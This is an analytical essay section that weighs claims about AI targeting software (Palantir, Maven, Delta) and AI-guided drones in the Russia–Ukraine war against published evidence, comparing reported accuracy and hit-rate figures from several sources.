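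Ignatius had watched the software mark Russian equipment on a satellite map of Bakhmut, a city in eastern Ukraine, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Babel. The program combined commercial satellite images, scouts' reports and infrared images that reveal recent movement or firing. It then suggested which of the available weapons suited each target, and once a commander had chosen, the gun or rocket crew received the order in the same program. Ignatius thought Western targeting advice had influenced the operations around Izium and Kherson.

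A demonstration like this is good evidence that the program existed and could do these things, but it provides little evidence of how many guns fired on the program's advice or how often the equipment on the map was really there. Ignatius's named sources also had a stake in the story. Milley's forces were helping Ukraine, and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, was selling the software. Karp compared the gap between a digital and an analogue army to the gap between a country with nuclear warheads and one without.

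Karp made his best-known claim on 1 February 2023, a year before TIME put "The First AI War" on its cover. Dastin (2023) reported for Reuters that Karp said Palantir was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine", and that a spokesperson said the software helped to target tanks and artillery. Karp was in a position to know something about this, since he had met President Zelensky in Ukraine in June 2022 and the company had opened an office there. But Dastin's report gives no number of targets, so nobody could check "most".

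Two weeks later, at a summit on military AI in The Hague, Karp went further. He said the ability to choose and use the right technology "will determine what happens on the battlefield", Semafor reported. AI Business' *Palantir CEO* quoted him as calling Russia's lack of AI a "massive disadvantage". He offered no new evidence for these claims about effect and outcome.

### Which software, and who used it

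Ukraine's forces and their American helpers ran several systems at once, and Ukrainians had built most of them.

| System | Main users | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir's platform | Mostly higher headquarters and planners | Combines satellite, sensor and other data, and proposes weapons for targets |
| Delta | Most of Ukraine's armed forces | Gives units a shared digital map of the battlefield, with other tools added later |
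| Kropyva | Artillery and other front-line units | Shows a map on a tablet and calculates firing data |
| GIS Arta | Artillery | Passes a target to guns within range |
| Maven Smart System | A US targeting cell in Germany | Detects objects in images and shows them beside other intelligence |

Delta matters most for judging Karp's claim. In *Private Tech Companies, the State, and the New Character of War* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Bienvenue, Kelton and colleagues describe how Ukrainians built it from the bottom up, starting with a digital map. It grew into a set of programs that most of the military uses, from front-line soldiers to top commanders. Ukraine wanted it partly to keep control of its command system rather than depend on a foreign company.

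Kropyva and GIS Arta are older than the full-scale invasion. They are mainly tools for mapping, calculation and messaging, and do not depend on machine learning. When a drone operator spots a gun and a Ukrainian battery works out its fire in Kropyva, the whole attack can take place without Palantir and with little that deserves to be called AI. These attacks also count as targeting, so Karp's "most" is right only if Palantir's software was used in more attacks than were carried out this way. Nobody has published a count of Ukrainian fire missions by the software used.

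Palantir's software seems to be used at higher levels of command than Delta. *Palantir's laboratory* (Events in Ukraine, 2026), published in a newsletter hostile to the company, suggests that only senior planners use it, while Delta serves units at the front. Other reports fit this. In May 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, listed the joint work since 2022 as analysing air attacks, processing intelligence and planning strikes deep inside Russia. According to The Insider, military intelligence plans its long-range drone flights with a platform called PRISMA, which analyses earlier missions for gaps in Russian air defences and can process thousands of routes at once. A pro-war Russian Telegram channel has suggested that PRISMA runs on top of a Palantir product, but the channel is a poor source.

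### The American cell in Germany

The United States had been using Maven against insurgents since 2017. Ukraine was the first big conventional war in which it could try the system, though Americans were not supposed to do the shooting. US and Ukrainian officers began working together in Wiesbaden, Germany, in the spring of 2022, according to Wichita Liberty's *The Secret History of America's Involvement in the Ukraine War*, a summary of a New York Times investigation by Adam Entous.

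At first the AI performed poorly. Katrina Manson, who wrote *Project Maven*, told Bateman that nobody had adapted it to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The staff, reinforced by the 18th Airborne Corps, collected more satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight. The retraining used images of the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the software began to detect objects.

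The Americans passed what they found to the Ukrainians as "points of information", a phrase meant to fall just short of the legal definition of a target. President Biden had forbidden US forces to target Russians directly. By Manson's account, sometimes only seconds passed between an American detection and a Ukrainian decision to send a weapon. The Ukrainians could hardly have done much checking of their own in that time, so the distinction may have mattered more to officials in Washington than to the Ukrainians deciding whether to fire.

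Maven also monitored social media. Manson told Hendrix that the system registered a signal whenever someone posted a missile explosion, and that analysts used posts to judge whether people in an area were losing the will to resist Russia. This helped the Americans advise Ukraine on where to send scarce troops and munitions. The accuracy of such judgments would be much harder to measure than the accuracy of identifying tanks.

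The best account of the cell's early value comes from *New Cold Wars*, a book by David Sanger of The New York Times, which the Australian Financial Review extracted as *Eric Schmidt is helping build Ukraine's war machine* (2024). Early in the war, a senior American official met a Ukrainian general on the Polish border with Maven running on a tablet in his car. The general was certain that his troops had retaken a city. The data on the tablet suggested otherwise, and a field commander confirmed by phone that the American was right.

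Sanger's story strongly supports sharing American intelligence, but it is weaker evidence for the value of AI. The tablet showed intelligence feeds, including intercepted Russian conversations, and Sanger does not credit the discovery to an algorithm. A good map with the same feeds might have answered the question just as quickly.

Ukraine received a version of Maven that left out the most sensitive American sources. Ukrainians then built their own system, which Sanger calls a "shadow" Maven, from commercial satellite images, Twitter and Telegram posts, drone video and the locations of Russian soldiers' phones. The system helped them hit Russian artillery.

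### The picture that did not reach the trenches

In April 2024, sixteen months after Ignatius's column, Sanger reported mixed results. Generals did get a single, usable picture of Russian movements, with algorithms that tried to predict where Russian troops would go next. The hope that soldiers in the trenches would also get this picture on phones or tablets had "never been realised", according to field commanders.

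Ignatius had reported that each Ukrainian brigade had one soldier responsible for the software. If that was typical, the system reached brigade headquarters, which command thousands of people, and the two accounts are compatible. Carnegie's statement that front-line soldiers use Delta probably doesn't contradict the commanders, because Carnegie was writing twenty months later about a Ukrainian system, and the commanders were describing the first two years of an American-led effort.

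Sanger also found that Russia had adapted faster than expected. Russia barely used electronic warfare, the jamming and deception of radio signals, in the first year. Later it jammed heavily, confusing drones that the United States had helped to supply and at times sending even American HIMARS guided rockets off course. This reduced the value of Maven and Palantir's software, even though the software itself had not failed, because finding a target is less useful if the rocket then misses it.

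Milley changed his mind too. In the summer of 2023, about half a year after he spoke of a decisive advantage, he recalled that officials had first expected a cyberwar and then a tank war like those of the Second World War. He said that on some days the war in Ukraine looked like the First World War.

### How often Maven recognised a tank

According to Euromaidan Press, the software Ukraine used in 2022 could identify military equipment with high precision, even under snow or mud. Later figures for Maven were very different. *NYT* (York, 2024), an article in the Kyiv Independent, relays a Bloomberg report that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow.

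Published accounts differ on the last number. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* also cites Bloomberg, but reports US officials as saying that accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in desert such as western Iraq, where the weather can quickly change the look of the land. It lists snow, thick foliage and decoys among the things that hinder the software. Both versions may be true, since Bloomberg has reported on Maven more than once. The figures for soldiers and for Maven overall are the same in every account.

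These figures seem to come from tests, since Tech Brew attributes the 60 and 84 per cent to US military testing as of 2024. Maven's score doesn't disprove what Ignatius reported about the Ukrainian software, which is a different product trained on different data. But the score does make a claim of high precision under snow hard to believe without a published test, especially as the Pentagon had been working on the problem for five years by then.

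Maven can still be useful with a lower score because it can scan far more images. Suppose 1,000 images each contain one tank, and analysts have time to check only 200. If they spot 84 per cent of the tanks in those images, they find 168. Software that scans all 1,000 images finds 600 tanks at a 60 per cent detection rate and 300 at 30 per cent. The analysts can then spend their time checking its detections.

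That calculation and the published figures both leave out false alarms. If the software marked ten rocks or haystacks for every tank, the analysts would have thousands of detections to sort through and might end up no better off. None of these reports compares analysts with and without the software over the same number of working hours, which is the comparison that matters.

The scores are also old. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) says that the system has by all accounts improved greatly since 2024, but this improvement came too late to support a claim made in 2022.

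### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best evidence for this kind of software still comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, where 20 people matched the Iraq war's targeting cell of more than 2,000. The original source is *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Its researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise.

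The corps did this in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. Practice targets do not jam radios or relocate to avoid attack, so the result does not show that 20 people could do the same in Ukraine. Probasco does not define "performance" or give the measurements behind the match, and she says that details of the system were not suitable for publication. The 20 presumably also exclude engineers from the 21 or more companies that took part, though some of these engineers worked beside the soldiers.

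Still, even if the true saving were tenfold rather than a hundredfold, it would matter a great deal to an army as short of trained staff officers as Ukraine's. Most of the gain probably came from moving data, not from recognising objects. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, who led Project Maven in its early years, said that before such systems people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If that is roughly right, automating the gathering alone could save most of the labour.

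The study also shows how soldiers dealt with unreliable algorithms. Some noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. In other cases, operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. This is reassuring, but only about soldiers in exercises, who had engineers at hand and were not under fire.

Evidence from Ukraine itself also suggests large labour savings on particular tasks. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that AI replaces 99 per cent of the human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. It adds that the systems typically do not find, select and attack a target by themselves.

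In their Carnegie paper, Bienvenue and colleagues call the help that technology companies gave Ukraine in the first months of the war vital, but they are less favourable about what came later. In February 2022 Ukraine's forces could not manage essential intelligence tasks with their own software and hardware, and commercial firms supplied tools that the government was too slow to provide or could not provide at scale. By February 2024 at least eighteen US technology companies were supporting Ukraine's war effort or its civilians. Bienvenue and colleagues note that Palantir's claim about targeting has little independent verification, doubt that officers can always judge heavily marketed products, and find the strategic value of the data hard to determine.

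### What Karp said in 2026

On 12 May 2026 Karp returned to Kyiv and gave an interview to the Ukrainian state outlet UNITED24 Media, published as *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine*. He praised Ukraine's targeting system and said, "Parts of that system are us", adding that Ukrainians had built a large part of it. The interviewer noted that this was more cautious than his earlier claim.

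His audience may explain some of the caution. He was a guest in Ukraine speaking to government media, which would not have welcomed the claim that an American company did most of the army's targeting. The next day the German newspaper Die Welt published an interview in which he complained that Berlin would not buy from Palantir. He said in it that Ukraine's forces used Palantir's software "like an operating system for war", down to the level of individual units, according to Events in Ukraine.

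In the same German interview, however, Karp said that Ukrainians write and control almost all the code for air defence and targeting. He said Palantir has no access to it and "I couldn't tell you what they're doing". He meant this to reassure Germans worried about losing control of their data, but it also undermines his 2023 claim, because he cannot know what share of Ukraine's targeting depends on Palantir without seeing what Ukraine is doing. Palantir may have seen more in the early months, when its engineers were setting up the system.

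The two statements don't strictly conflict. In 2023 Karp was talking about which software Ukraine used, and in 2026 about who had built it. The Ukrainians had added a great deal in between, and they were still replacing parts of the software in July 2026. Amir (2026), in *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack*, described a Ukrainian planning system aimed at the one software layer that Palantir still owned. By then Karp's claim about "most of the targeting" was almost certainly wrong, and it remains unproven for early 2023. The fairest reading is that Palantir's software was important to Ukrainian headquarters, and that Karp expressed this importance as a share of targeting that he could not have measured.

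### What tipped the balance

In his title, Ignatius made a claim about the outcome of a war that was then ten months old and is now in its fifth year. The following summer provided a rough test. Ukraine attacked in June 2023 with more Western equipment than before and software that had been improving for more than a year. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank sceptical of American military aid, recalls that many experts had confidently expected Ukraine to break through to Crimea within months. The offensive failed, and the front barely moved for the rest of the year.

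If software had been the main reason for the victories of 2022, it should have helped at least as much in 2023. Russia's forces and defences had changed far more than the software. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through a thinly held part of the front in the Kharkiv region. By the following summer Russia had called up some 300,000 men and laid deep belts of mines and trenches across the south, and software could help locate the mines but not clear them.

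Russian mistakes had also supplied much of the data. In the first year soldiers left their phones on, posted photographs that gave away their positions, and talked over channels the Americans could hear. Algorithms and analysts turned this into targets. Software deserves part of the credit, but it would have produced less against a more disciplined enemy, and its advantage was likely to shrink as the Russians learned. Sanger's account of their adaptation suggests this happened.

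Ammunition limits what any targeting system can do. For example, a battery that has 100 shells a day and needs ten for each target can attack ten targets, whether its software lists 20 or 200. A longer list helps the battery choose better targets, and more exact coordinates might reduce the ten shells to eight, allowing two more attacks, but neither improvement makes up for losing half the shells. Sanger concluded that Ukraine's ability to hold off Russia arguably depended more on basic weapons, especially artillery shells, than on new technology. The former Google chief Eric Schmidt, who invests in military drones and had reason to think otherwise, began to worry by the autumn of 2023 that innovation alone would not be enough against Russia's numbers.

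Western weapons and intelligence arrived in the same months as the software. The Pentagon has listed 272 howitzers, 10,000 Javelin anti-tank weapons and 40 mobile rocket launchers among its deliveries, according to the Bulgarian news agency BGNES's account of Entous's investigation. Entous found that at critical moments the partnership with the United States was the backbone of Ukrainian operations. Software was part of that partnership, because Maven helped the Americans find the information they passed on. But Maven would have been nearly useless without the satellites, intercepts and analysts, which would have been valuable on their own.

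Some of what Milley called technology was not AI either. Starlink, the satellite internet service, was often soldiers' only link to headquarters, Sanger writes. Delta and the American feeds both needed connections like these. A general who says technology gave Ukraine an edge may mean Starlink as much as any algorithm, and readers would not learn that from a headline about "the algorithm".

The software may still have mattered. A smaller army achieves a lot by holding its line, and better targeting may have helped Ukraine do so with fewer shells and staff. The same technology may also have contributed to the stalemate, since neither side can easily gather troops for an attack when the other can see them. Bateman asked Manson whether Ukraine had stayed in the fight longer or held territory because of these systems. She replied that helping with tactics is different from helping with strategy,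 and she named no ground that Ukraine had won or kept because of the systems.

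## Ukraine: drones said to find and hit targets by themselves

In September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's former defence minister, said that drones accounted for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Nine months earlier, The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) had reported that drones under full human control still far outnumbered those with AI and caused most battlefield wounds.

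Many accounts of the war merge the claim that drones changed it with the claim that AI in drones did. An FPV drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies by video from its camera, usually into its target. It needs no AI, so evidence that such drones kill many soldiers supports only the first claim. Manufacturers, officials and journalists made the second claim about Russian loitering munitions in 2022, about a Ukrainian drone called the Saker Scout in 2023, and from 2024 about software that steers an FPV drone over the last stretch to its target.

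### Russia's KUB and Lancet munitions

In March 2022, soon after the invasion, WIRED ran the headline "Russia's Killer Drone in Ukraine Raises Fears About AI in Warfare". The drone was the KUB-BLA, a small loitering munition made by a subsidiary of the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov. Fortune printed a similar warning that month, *A.I. drones used in the Ukraine war raise fears of killer robots* (Kahn, 2022). WIRED did say it was unclear whether the KUB had worked autonomously in Ukraine. Other outlets repeated the story without that caveat, as many had done with the Kargu-2 in Libya.

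In CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (2022), Gregory Allen, who had called Project Maven "game-changing" in 2017, examined WIRED's evidence. It consisted mainly of two company press releases. One described image-recognition software for drones sold to industry and agriculture, and did not mention the KUB or any military use. The other, from 2019, announced the KUB and said that its target coordinates were either entered manually or taken from its sensor's image.

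That description also fits an ordinary weapon whose operator picks a target from the video. An executive at Rostec, which part-owns Kalashnikov, had compared the KUB to an Israeli drone that works this way. Allen added that Kalashnikov was boasting about the KUB's use in Ukraine and would hardly have kept quiet about AI targeting. According to Russia Matters, the Russians used the KUB rarely and often to little effect, and nothing in its record of use confirmed the claim.

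Kalashnikov advertised its Lancet drone as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". Russia had already used the Lancet in Syria, but under remote control. In March 2023 Ukrainian authorities displayed one they had shot down, and The Kyiv Independent reported that it contained chips from the American companies NVIDIA and Xilinx. Such chips can run image recognition, so the wreckage made Kalashnikov's claim more believable, but it did not show what the drone had done in flight.

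Evidence of use came that October, in a video of an attack on a Ukrainian rocket launcher near Toretsk. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* reports that the operator kept the launcher inside a large square on the screen until a green border and the words "target acquired" appeared. The crosshair then stayed on the launcher until impact. The software seems to have followed a target that a person had already chosen. Russia Matters writes that other Russian drones usually scouted for Lancets. The operators of those drones therefore did most of the advertised "finding".

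Even the tracking is uncertain, because a video cannot show whether the software was steering the drone or only highlighting the target for the operator. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* made this point in February 2024, after the boxes had disappeared. The journalist David Hambling had looked at two weeks of new Lancet videos, and none seemed to have the "target locked" message. He concluded that Russia had introduced the software too early and withdrawn it. Three drone experts thought he was probably right, but one of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation could exist.

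Stepanenko (2025), in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, describes footage that fits his explanation. In January 2024 a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Lancet was still useful because it let a human operator attack artillery precisely at medium range, which Russia otherwise could not do.

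Russia has kept trying to field drones that find and hit targets by themselves. Stepanenko relays a Ukrainian specialist's account of a Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six in May 2025 and reportedly selected its targets without an operator's approval. TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* reports that debris from a Lancet, said to carry AI, fell in central Kyiv. In December 2025 a US Army paper, T2COM (2025), still called Russia's deployment of AI-enabled weapons "varied, but insufficient". The best evidence of Russian use is probably the wreckage of the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, more than four years after the headlines about the KUB.

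### Ukraine's Saker Scout

On 4 September 2023 Ukraine's defence ministry announced that it had approved the Saker Scout for combat. Shephard Media's *Ukraine approves artifiicial intelligence-enabled Saker drone for use in combat* describes the system as a reconnaissance drone with accompanying FPV drones. Software on the reconnaissance drone detected targets, including camouflaged ones, and passed on their coordinates so that the FPV drones could attack. In Espreso's *Saker Scout AI drone opens era of powerful changes on battlefield*, the Ukrainian military expert Riabykh described its main task the same way. He thought it could begin an era in which AI controlled the changes on the battlefield.

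A month later New Scientist reported that Ukraine was using the Saker Scout drone to attack by itself, and called this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the drone could carry three kilograms of explosive up to twelve kilometres and attacked vehicles such as tanks, not people. Nobody had confirmed any casualties.

In September the ministry announced the quadcopter as a scout, and in October the press described it as an attacker. Both descriptions may be accurate, since it could fly under manual control, as a scout, or as an autonomous attacker. But the October claim is broader, because it covers the whole targeting cycle rather than only the finding step. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security told Breaking Defense that it was hard to tell whether the drone could select and attack a target alone, and that she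 was "definitely on the skeptical side".

Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* objected to a different suggestion, that the drone was killing soldiers without a human command. It called this "somewhat spurious" because an artillery shell also kills people whom nobody picked out. That comparison seems weak, since a gun crew decides where each shell should land, while a Saker Scout in autonomous mode would make that decision itself.

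A later claim goes further than the one about the Saker Scout. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* relays a New Scientist report that Ukraine had tested quadcopters two years earlier that could attack without supervision. As they neared the front, the drones reportedly switched to an AI mode called "Terminator", then searched for targets and attacked them. Smith qualifies the report with "if accurate", and even if it is, a test would not show regular use.

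### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance leaves the choice of target to a person. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study of Ukrainian drone autonomy describes how an attack using one widely used system, the VGI-9, proceeds from launch to impact.

The pilot enters a PIN, which prevents Russian troops from using the targeting function on a captured drone, and flies by radio to the target area. The screen shows the drone's video, with an enlarged view in one corner, and a reading of the radio signal's strength relative to noise. When the reading falls towards zero, someone is jamming the link. The pilot can then switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through the jamming.

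Near the target, the pilot finds it on the video, confirms that it is the right object and locks on. The software then flies the drone. In a similar module by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the target in the image, another controls the flight, and a neural network updates the target's outline as it moves. A VGI-9 pilot can still make small corrections while the radio link works, for example towards a tank's thinner armour, and the drone continues if the link fails.

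Terminal guidance became valuable because of jamming. A jammer transmits a strong signal on the frequencies the drone and its pilot use, so neither can receive the other's signal. Both armies once reserved jammers for their most valuable equipment, but by 2024 ordinary trenches and vehicles had them too, according to *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a Reuters report in The Christian Science Monitor. Bondar writes that a portable Russian jammer covers a radius of 200 to 300 metres. A drone without terminal guidance loses contact with its pilot at the edge of that circle, just before the hardest part of the flight.

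The range of the lock therefore matters. The first modules from NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian software company, could take control 400 metres from the target. Against a jammer that reaches 300 metres, the pilot would have a margin of 100 metres, or five seconds at 20 metres a second. By summer 2025 the company's fifth version could lock on from 2,000 metres, according to The New York Times.

Software also helps where there is no jammer, because FPV drones often lose their signal close to the ground, where hills and buildings block it. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months, writes that pilots climbed, pointed the drone at the target and hoped it would keep going after the link broke.

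Terminal guidance does little against jammers placed away from the target. According to Stepanenko, one Ukrainian manufacturer told reporters in 2024 that Russia had put its jammers along the front line, where they disrupted drones soon after launch. A drone disrupted that early never gets close enough for its pilot to lock on to a target.

It is also debatable how new this is. Allen points out that heat-seeking missiles such as the Javelin have long followed a target that a soldier selected, without using neural networks. The change in Ukraine was in price. The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100 and fits the common types of FPV drone.

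### Promised and observed hit rates

A hit rate depends on what people count as an attempt and as a success. Attempts can include every mission commanders requested, every drone that took off, or only the drones that came near the target. A success can mean that the drone arrived, exploded or destroyed something.

The best-known claim comes from Bondar's study, which says that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. She based these figures on interviews. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct, but the study gives no supporting test results or strike records, and companies that sell such software benefit from a high number. Success here means arriving within what operators call a "reasonable" radius. At that distance, a drone would probably hit a tank, but not necessarily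 in a place that would destroy it.

The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. Bondar writes that the software makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which fits a rise from 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. From 10 per cent, the same result would be a sevenfold or eightfold increase. Elsewhere she reports that most FPV missions succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50 per cent. Compared with those pilots' rate, 70 to 80 per cent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high.

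The number had already circulated as a forecast. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to 30 to 50 per cent, and to as little as 10 per cent for new pilots, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted around 80 per cent with AI. When The Christian Science Monitor printed the Reuters story that autumn, it wrote in the introduction that early tests had found automated pilots far more likely to hit, but the article contained only the official's prediction. Eight months after the prediction, Bondar's interviewees said that drones with AI had achieved nearly the same rate. The software may have met expectations, or people in a small industry may have been repeating a number they all knew.

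Another high figure, a direct-hit rate of more than 70 per cent, comes from a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee, according to DroneXL. The Bumblebee is an attack drone from a venture led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The web address of DroneXL's article calls the figure a "kill rate", which the pamphlet does not claim. The New York Times describes an attack that shows the difference between a hit and a kill. Russian jammers had stopped two ordinary FPV drones sent against a suspected drone team in a warehouse. A Bumblebee then lost its signal too, but carried on and exploded against the outer wall. Nobody could tell whether it had harmed anyone, though the pilot expected the team to move.

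The figures from outside the industry are lower, but they describe drones that people flew by hand. In February 2025 RUSI's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* reported that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. Jajcay kept statistics on his own team in the Donbas in 2024 and 2025. In 43 per cent of the team's sorties, the drone hit its intended target and its charge exploded. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent if he included missions that the team declined because of weather, technical faults or jamming.

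| Source | Drones | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Most FPV missions | 10–15% | "Successful" missions, not further defined |
| CSIS | FPV drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% | Arrivals close to the target |
| Official quoted by Reuters | Most FPV units, mid-2024 | 30–50% | Hits, probably as a share of launches |
| Bumblebee pamphlet | Drones with terminal guidance | Over 70% | Direct hits, total not stated |
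| RUSI | Ukrainian FPV drones, 2024 | 20–40% | Arrivals as a share of drones used |
| Jajcay | One team's launched drones | 43% | Hits that exploded |
| Jajcay | The same team's requested missions | 20–30% | Hits that exploded |

None of these rates measures how many targets were destroyed. The closest figure to that comes from NORDA, whose chief operating officer told Reuters in 2024 that its software had "definitely" destroyed three tanks and hit many supply targets. By then the company had delivered more than 10,000 units. These figures don't give a success rate, because many of the units may still have been in storage and, he said, jamming around valuable targets often prevented anyone from seeing the result.

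Jajcay's numbers allow a rough check on whether software could raise a team's success rate to 70 or 80 per cent. Out of 100 sorties, Russian jamming brought down 31 drones, 43 drones hit the target and exploded, and about 10 hit it without exploding. If terminal guidance had saved all 31 jammed drones, and they had then done as well as the other 69, the team would have scored about 77 hits, about 62 of them exploding. Bondar's range is therefore believable for a heavily jammed sector if it counts all hits, but not if it counts only those that explode, because guidance software does not fix faulty detonators.

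Even that calculation favours the software, since it assumes that the software flies as well as the pilot and that jamming always starts after the lock. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-enhanced drones tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. According to Stepanenko, a manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years said in May 2025 that it was still "raw" and worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used near the front. FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres, and the software had trouble following moving ones.

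This conflicts with NORDA's figure of 2,000 metres, but the technology was changing quickly and the two companies were using different equipment. A New York Times reporter watched a NORDA drone repeatedly chase a car on its own while the driver tried to shake it off. He noted that the test was easy, with a single slow car in daylight and no trees or power lines in the way. An FPV operator named Michael, quoted in a Forbes article that Euromaidan Press summarised in March 2025, said that the software struggled with soldiers in woodland and that finding targets was especially hard in summer. He thought it would be most useful against cars, motorcycles and small groups of infantry on roads.

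Terminal guidance most likely helps an average pilot a great deal under jamming, but helps a very good pilot with a clear signal little or not at all. That would still matter to an army short of trained people. According to Jajcay, a basic course for Ukrainian drone pilots takes about five weeks, while Bondar was told that soldiers could learn the autonomous functions in a day or less.

### How many drones carry the software

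In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built or ordered that year. By the end of 2025 NORDA alone had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 modules, equal to a little over 1 per cent of the four million drones that Ukraine said it could produce in a year. Other companies make similar modules, so the true share was higher, but it was still well below half because human-controlled drones far outnumbered the rest.

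The newest figures, from autumn 2026, are for fibre-optic drones, a rival solution to jamming. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. In September 2026 these made up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard was using, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* (Vivdych, 2026). The National Guard includes the 13th Khartia Brigade, which flew the Bumblebee against the warehouse, so a force with access to one of the most advanced AI drones in the war came to rely mostly on cable-guided drones.

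Stepanenko had anticipated this. In her account, both armies ran into trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to mass-producing fibre-optic drones, a variation on decades-old wire-guided weapons. The cable can snag and keeps the drone from circling or doubling back, and in 2025 ten kilometres of it doubled the drone's price. Terminal guidance therefore still has a role, particularly at longer distances.

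Fedorov's 95 per cent does not separate drones with AI from those without, and neither he nor Vivdych says what share of drones have terminal guidance. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), an overview published the same month by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, says that AI helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

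AI may have mattered more on long flights than in the final seconds of an attack. Ukraine's long-range drones compare what their cameras see with stored satellite and terrain data, which lets them cross the belt of jammers along the Russian border without satellite navigation. One of them, the Lyutyi, reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries by early 2025. But Bondar found that operators steered its final approach mainly by hand, after studying a 15-to-20-page mission plan written by analysts, so the Lyutyi was not finding and hitting these targets by itself.

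### Whether drones revolutionised the war

Sceptics made mistakes as well. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (*International Security*, 2022), Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli and colleagues argued that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming and need the support of other forces to be effective. Their evidence came from Libya, Syria and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Many analysts shared this general view. Allen wrote in 2022 that drones had already done better in Ukraine than most analysts had expected, since many had thought before the war that drones were useful against insurgents but not against an army like Russia's.

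Losses since then have been far larger than that view suggested. Jajcay, who is no enthusiast, thinks the claim that drones cause 60 to 70 per cent of battlefield casualties is broadly accurate. A Small Wars Journal article from May 2026 gives a Ukrainian estimate that drones contribute to up to 80 per cent of Russian targets hit. Fedorov's figure of 95 per cent, from four months later, is a share of strikes.

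These numbers do not form a trend, because casualties, targets hit and strikes are different things. A drone that spots for a howitzer "contributes to" a hit that the shell makes. Counts of strikes also overstate what drones achieve by themselves. Jajcay found that the vast majority of his team's sorties were against targets that a mortar or another drone had already hit, and that fewer than one in ten did something only an FPV drone could do. Still, every estimate is above half, and only very large errors would be consistent with the minor role that many analysts had given drones.

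The sceptics were right about jamming, which brought down almost a third of Jajcay's sorties, but wrong to conclude that drones in general were weak because each one was. If a sortie costs about $500 and 20 to 40 per cent of drones arrive, each arrival costs $1,250 to $2,500, which is very little to pay for a chance to hit a tank. Pettyjohn told Breaking Defense that both armies would rather buy lots of drones "and count on some of them making it through".

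Whether this amounts to a revolution depends partly on what drones are compared with. Jajcay never attacked a target out of mortar range. Mortar shells cost less than $100 and arrive within five minutes, while his drones took about 15. He advised NATO armies to buy mortars first. His advice assumes a good supply of ammunition, which Ukraine often lacked, so drones may have caused a high share of losses partly because shells were scarce.

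In *Drones haven't won the fight in Ukraine*, Baker cites defence experts who see the heavy use of drones as a workaround for such weaknesses. They accept that drones have reshaped how both armies fight, but not that drones have decided the war. The Australian Army Research Centre considers drones a structural shift in warfare, because an army's strength now depends on how fast it can design, build and adapt them. These views are largely compatible, since the first is mainly about the outcome of this war and the second is about how warfare is changing in general. The claim that drones changed how the war is fought has held up well.

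The claim that AI in drones changed the war has not held up so far, but its sceptics were also partly wrong. Pettyjohn doubted in early 2024 that onboard AI would spread in this war, because it would make cheap drones too expensive. A year later The Fourth Law was selling its module for a tenth to a fifth of what one of Jajcay's sorties cost, and by the end of 2025 both sides were using drones with autonomous functions every day. In June 2025 Stepanenko made a more cautious forecast that AI drones might soon take on particular jobs, such as attacking armoured vehicles or aircraft, but were unlikely to replace the mass of ordinary FPV drones in the coming months. They had not replaced them by the end of that year.

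## Iran 2026: a thousand targets in a day

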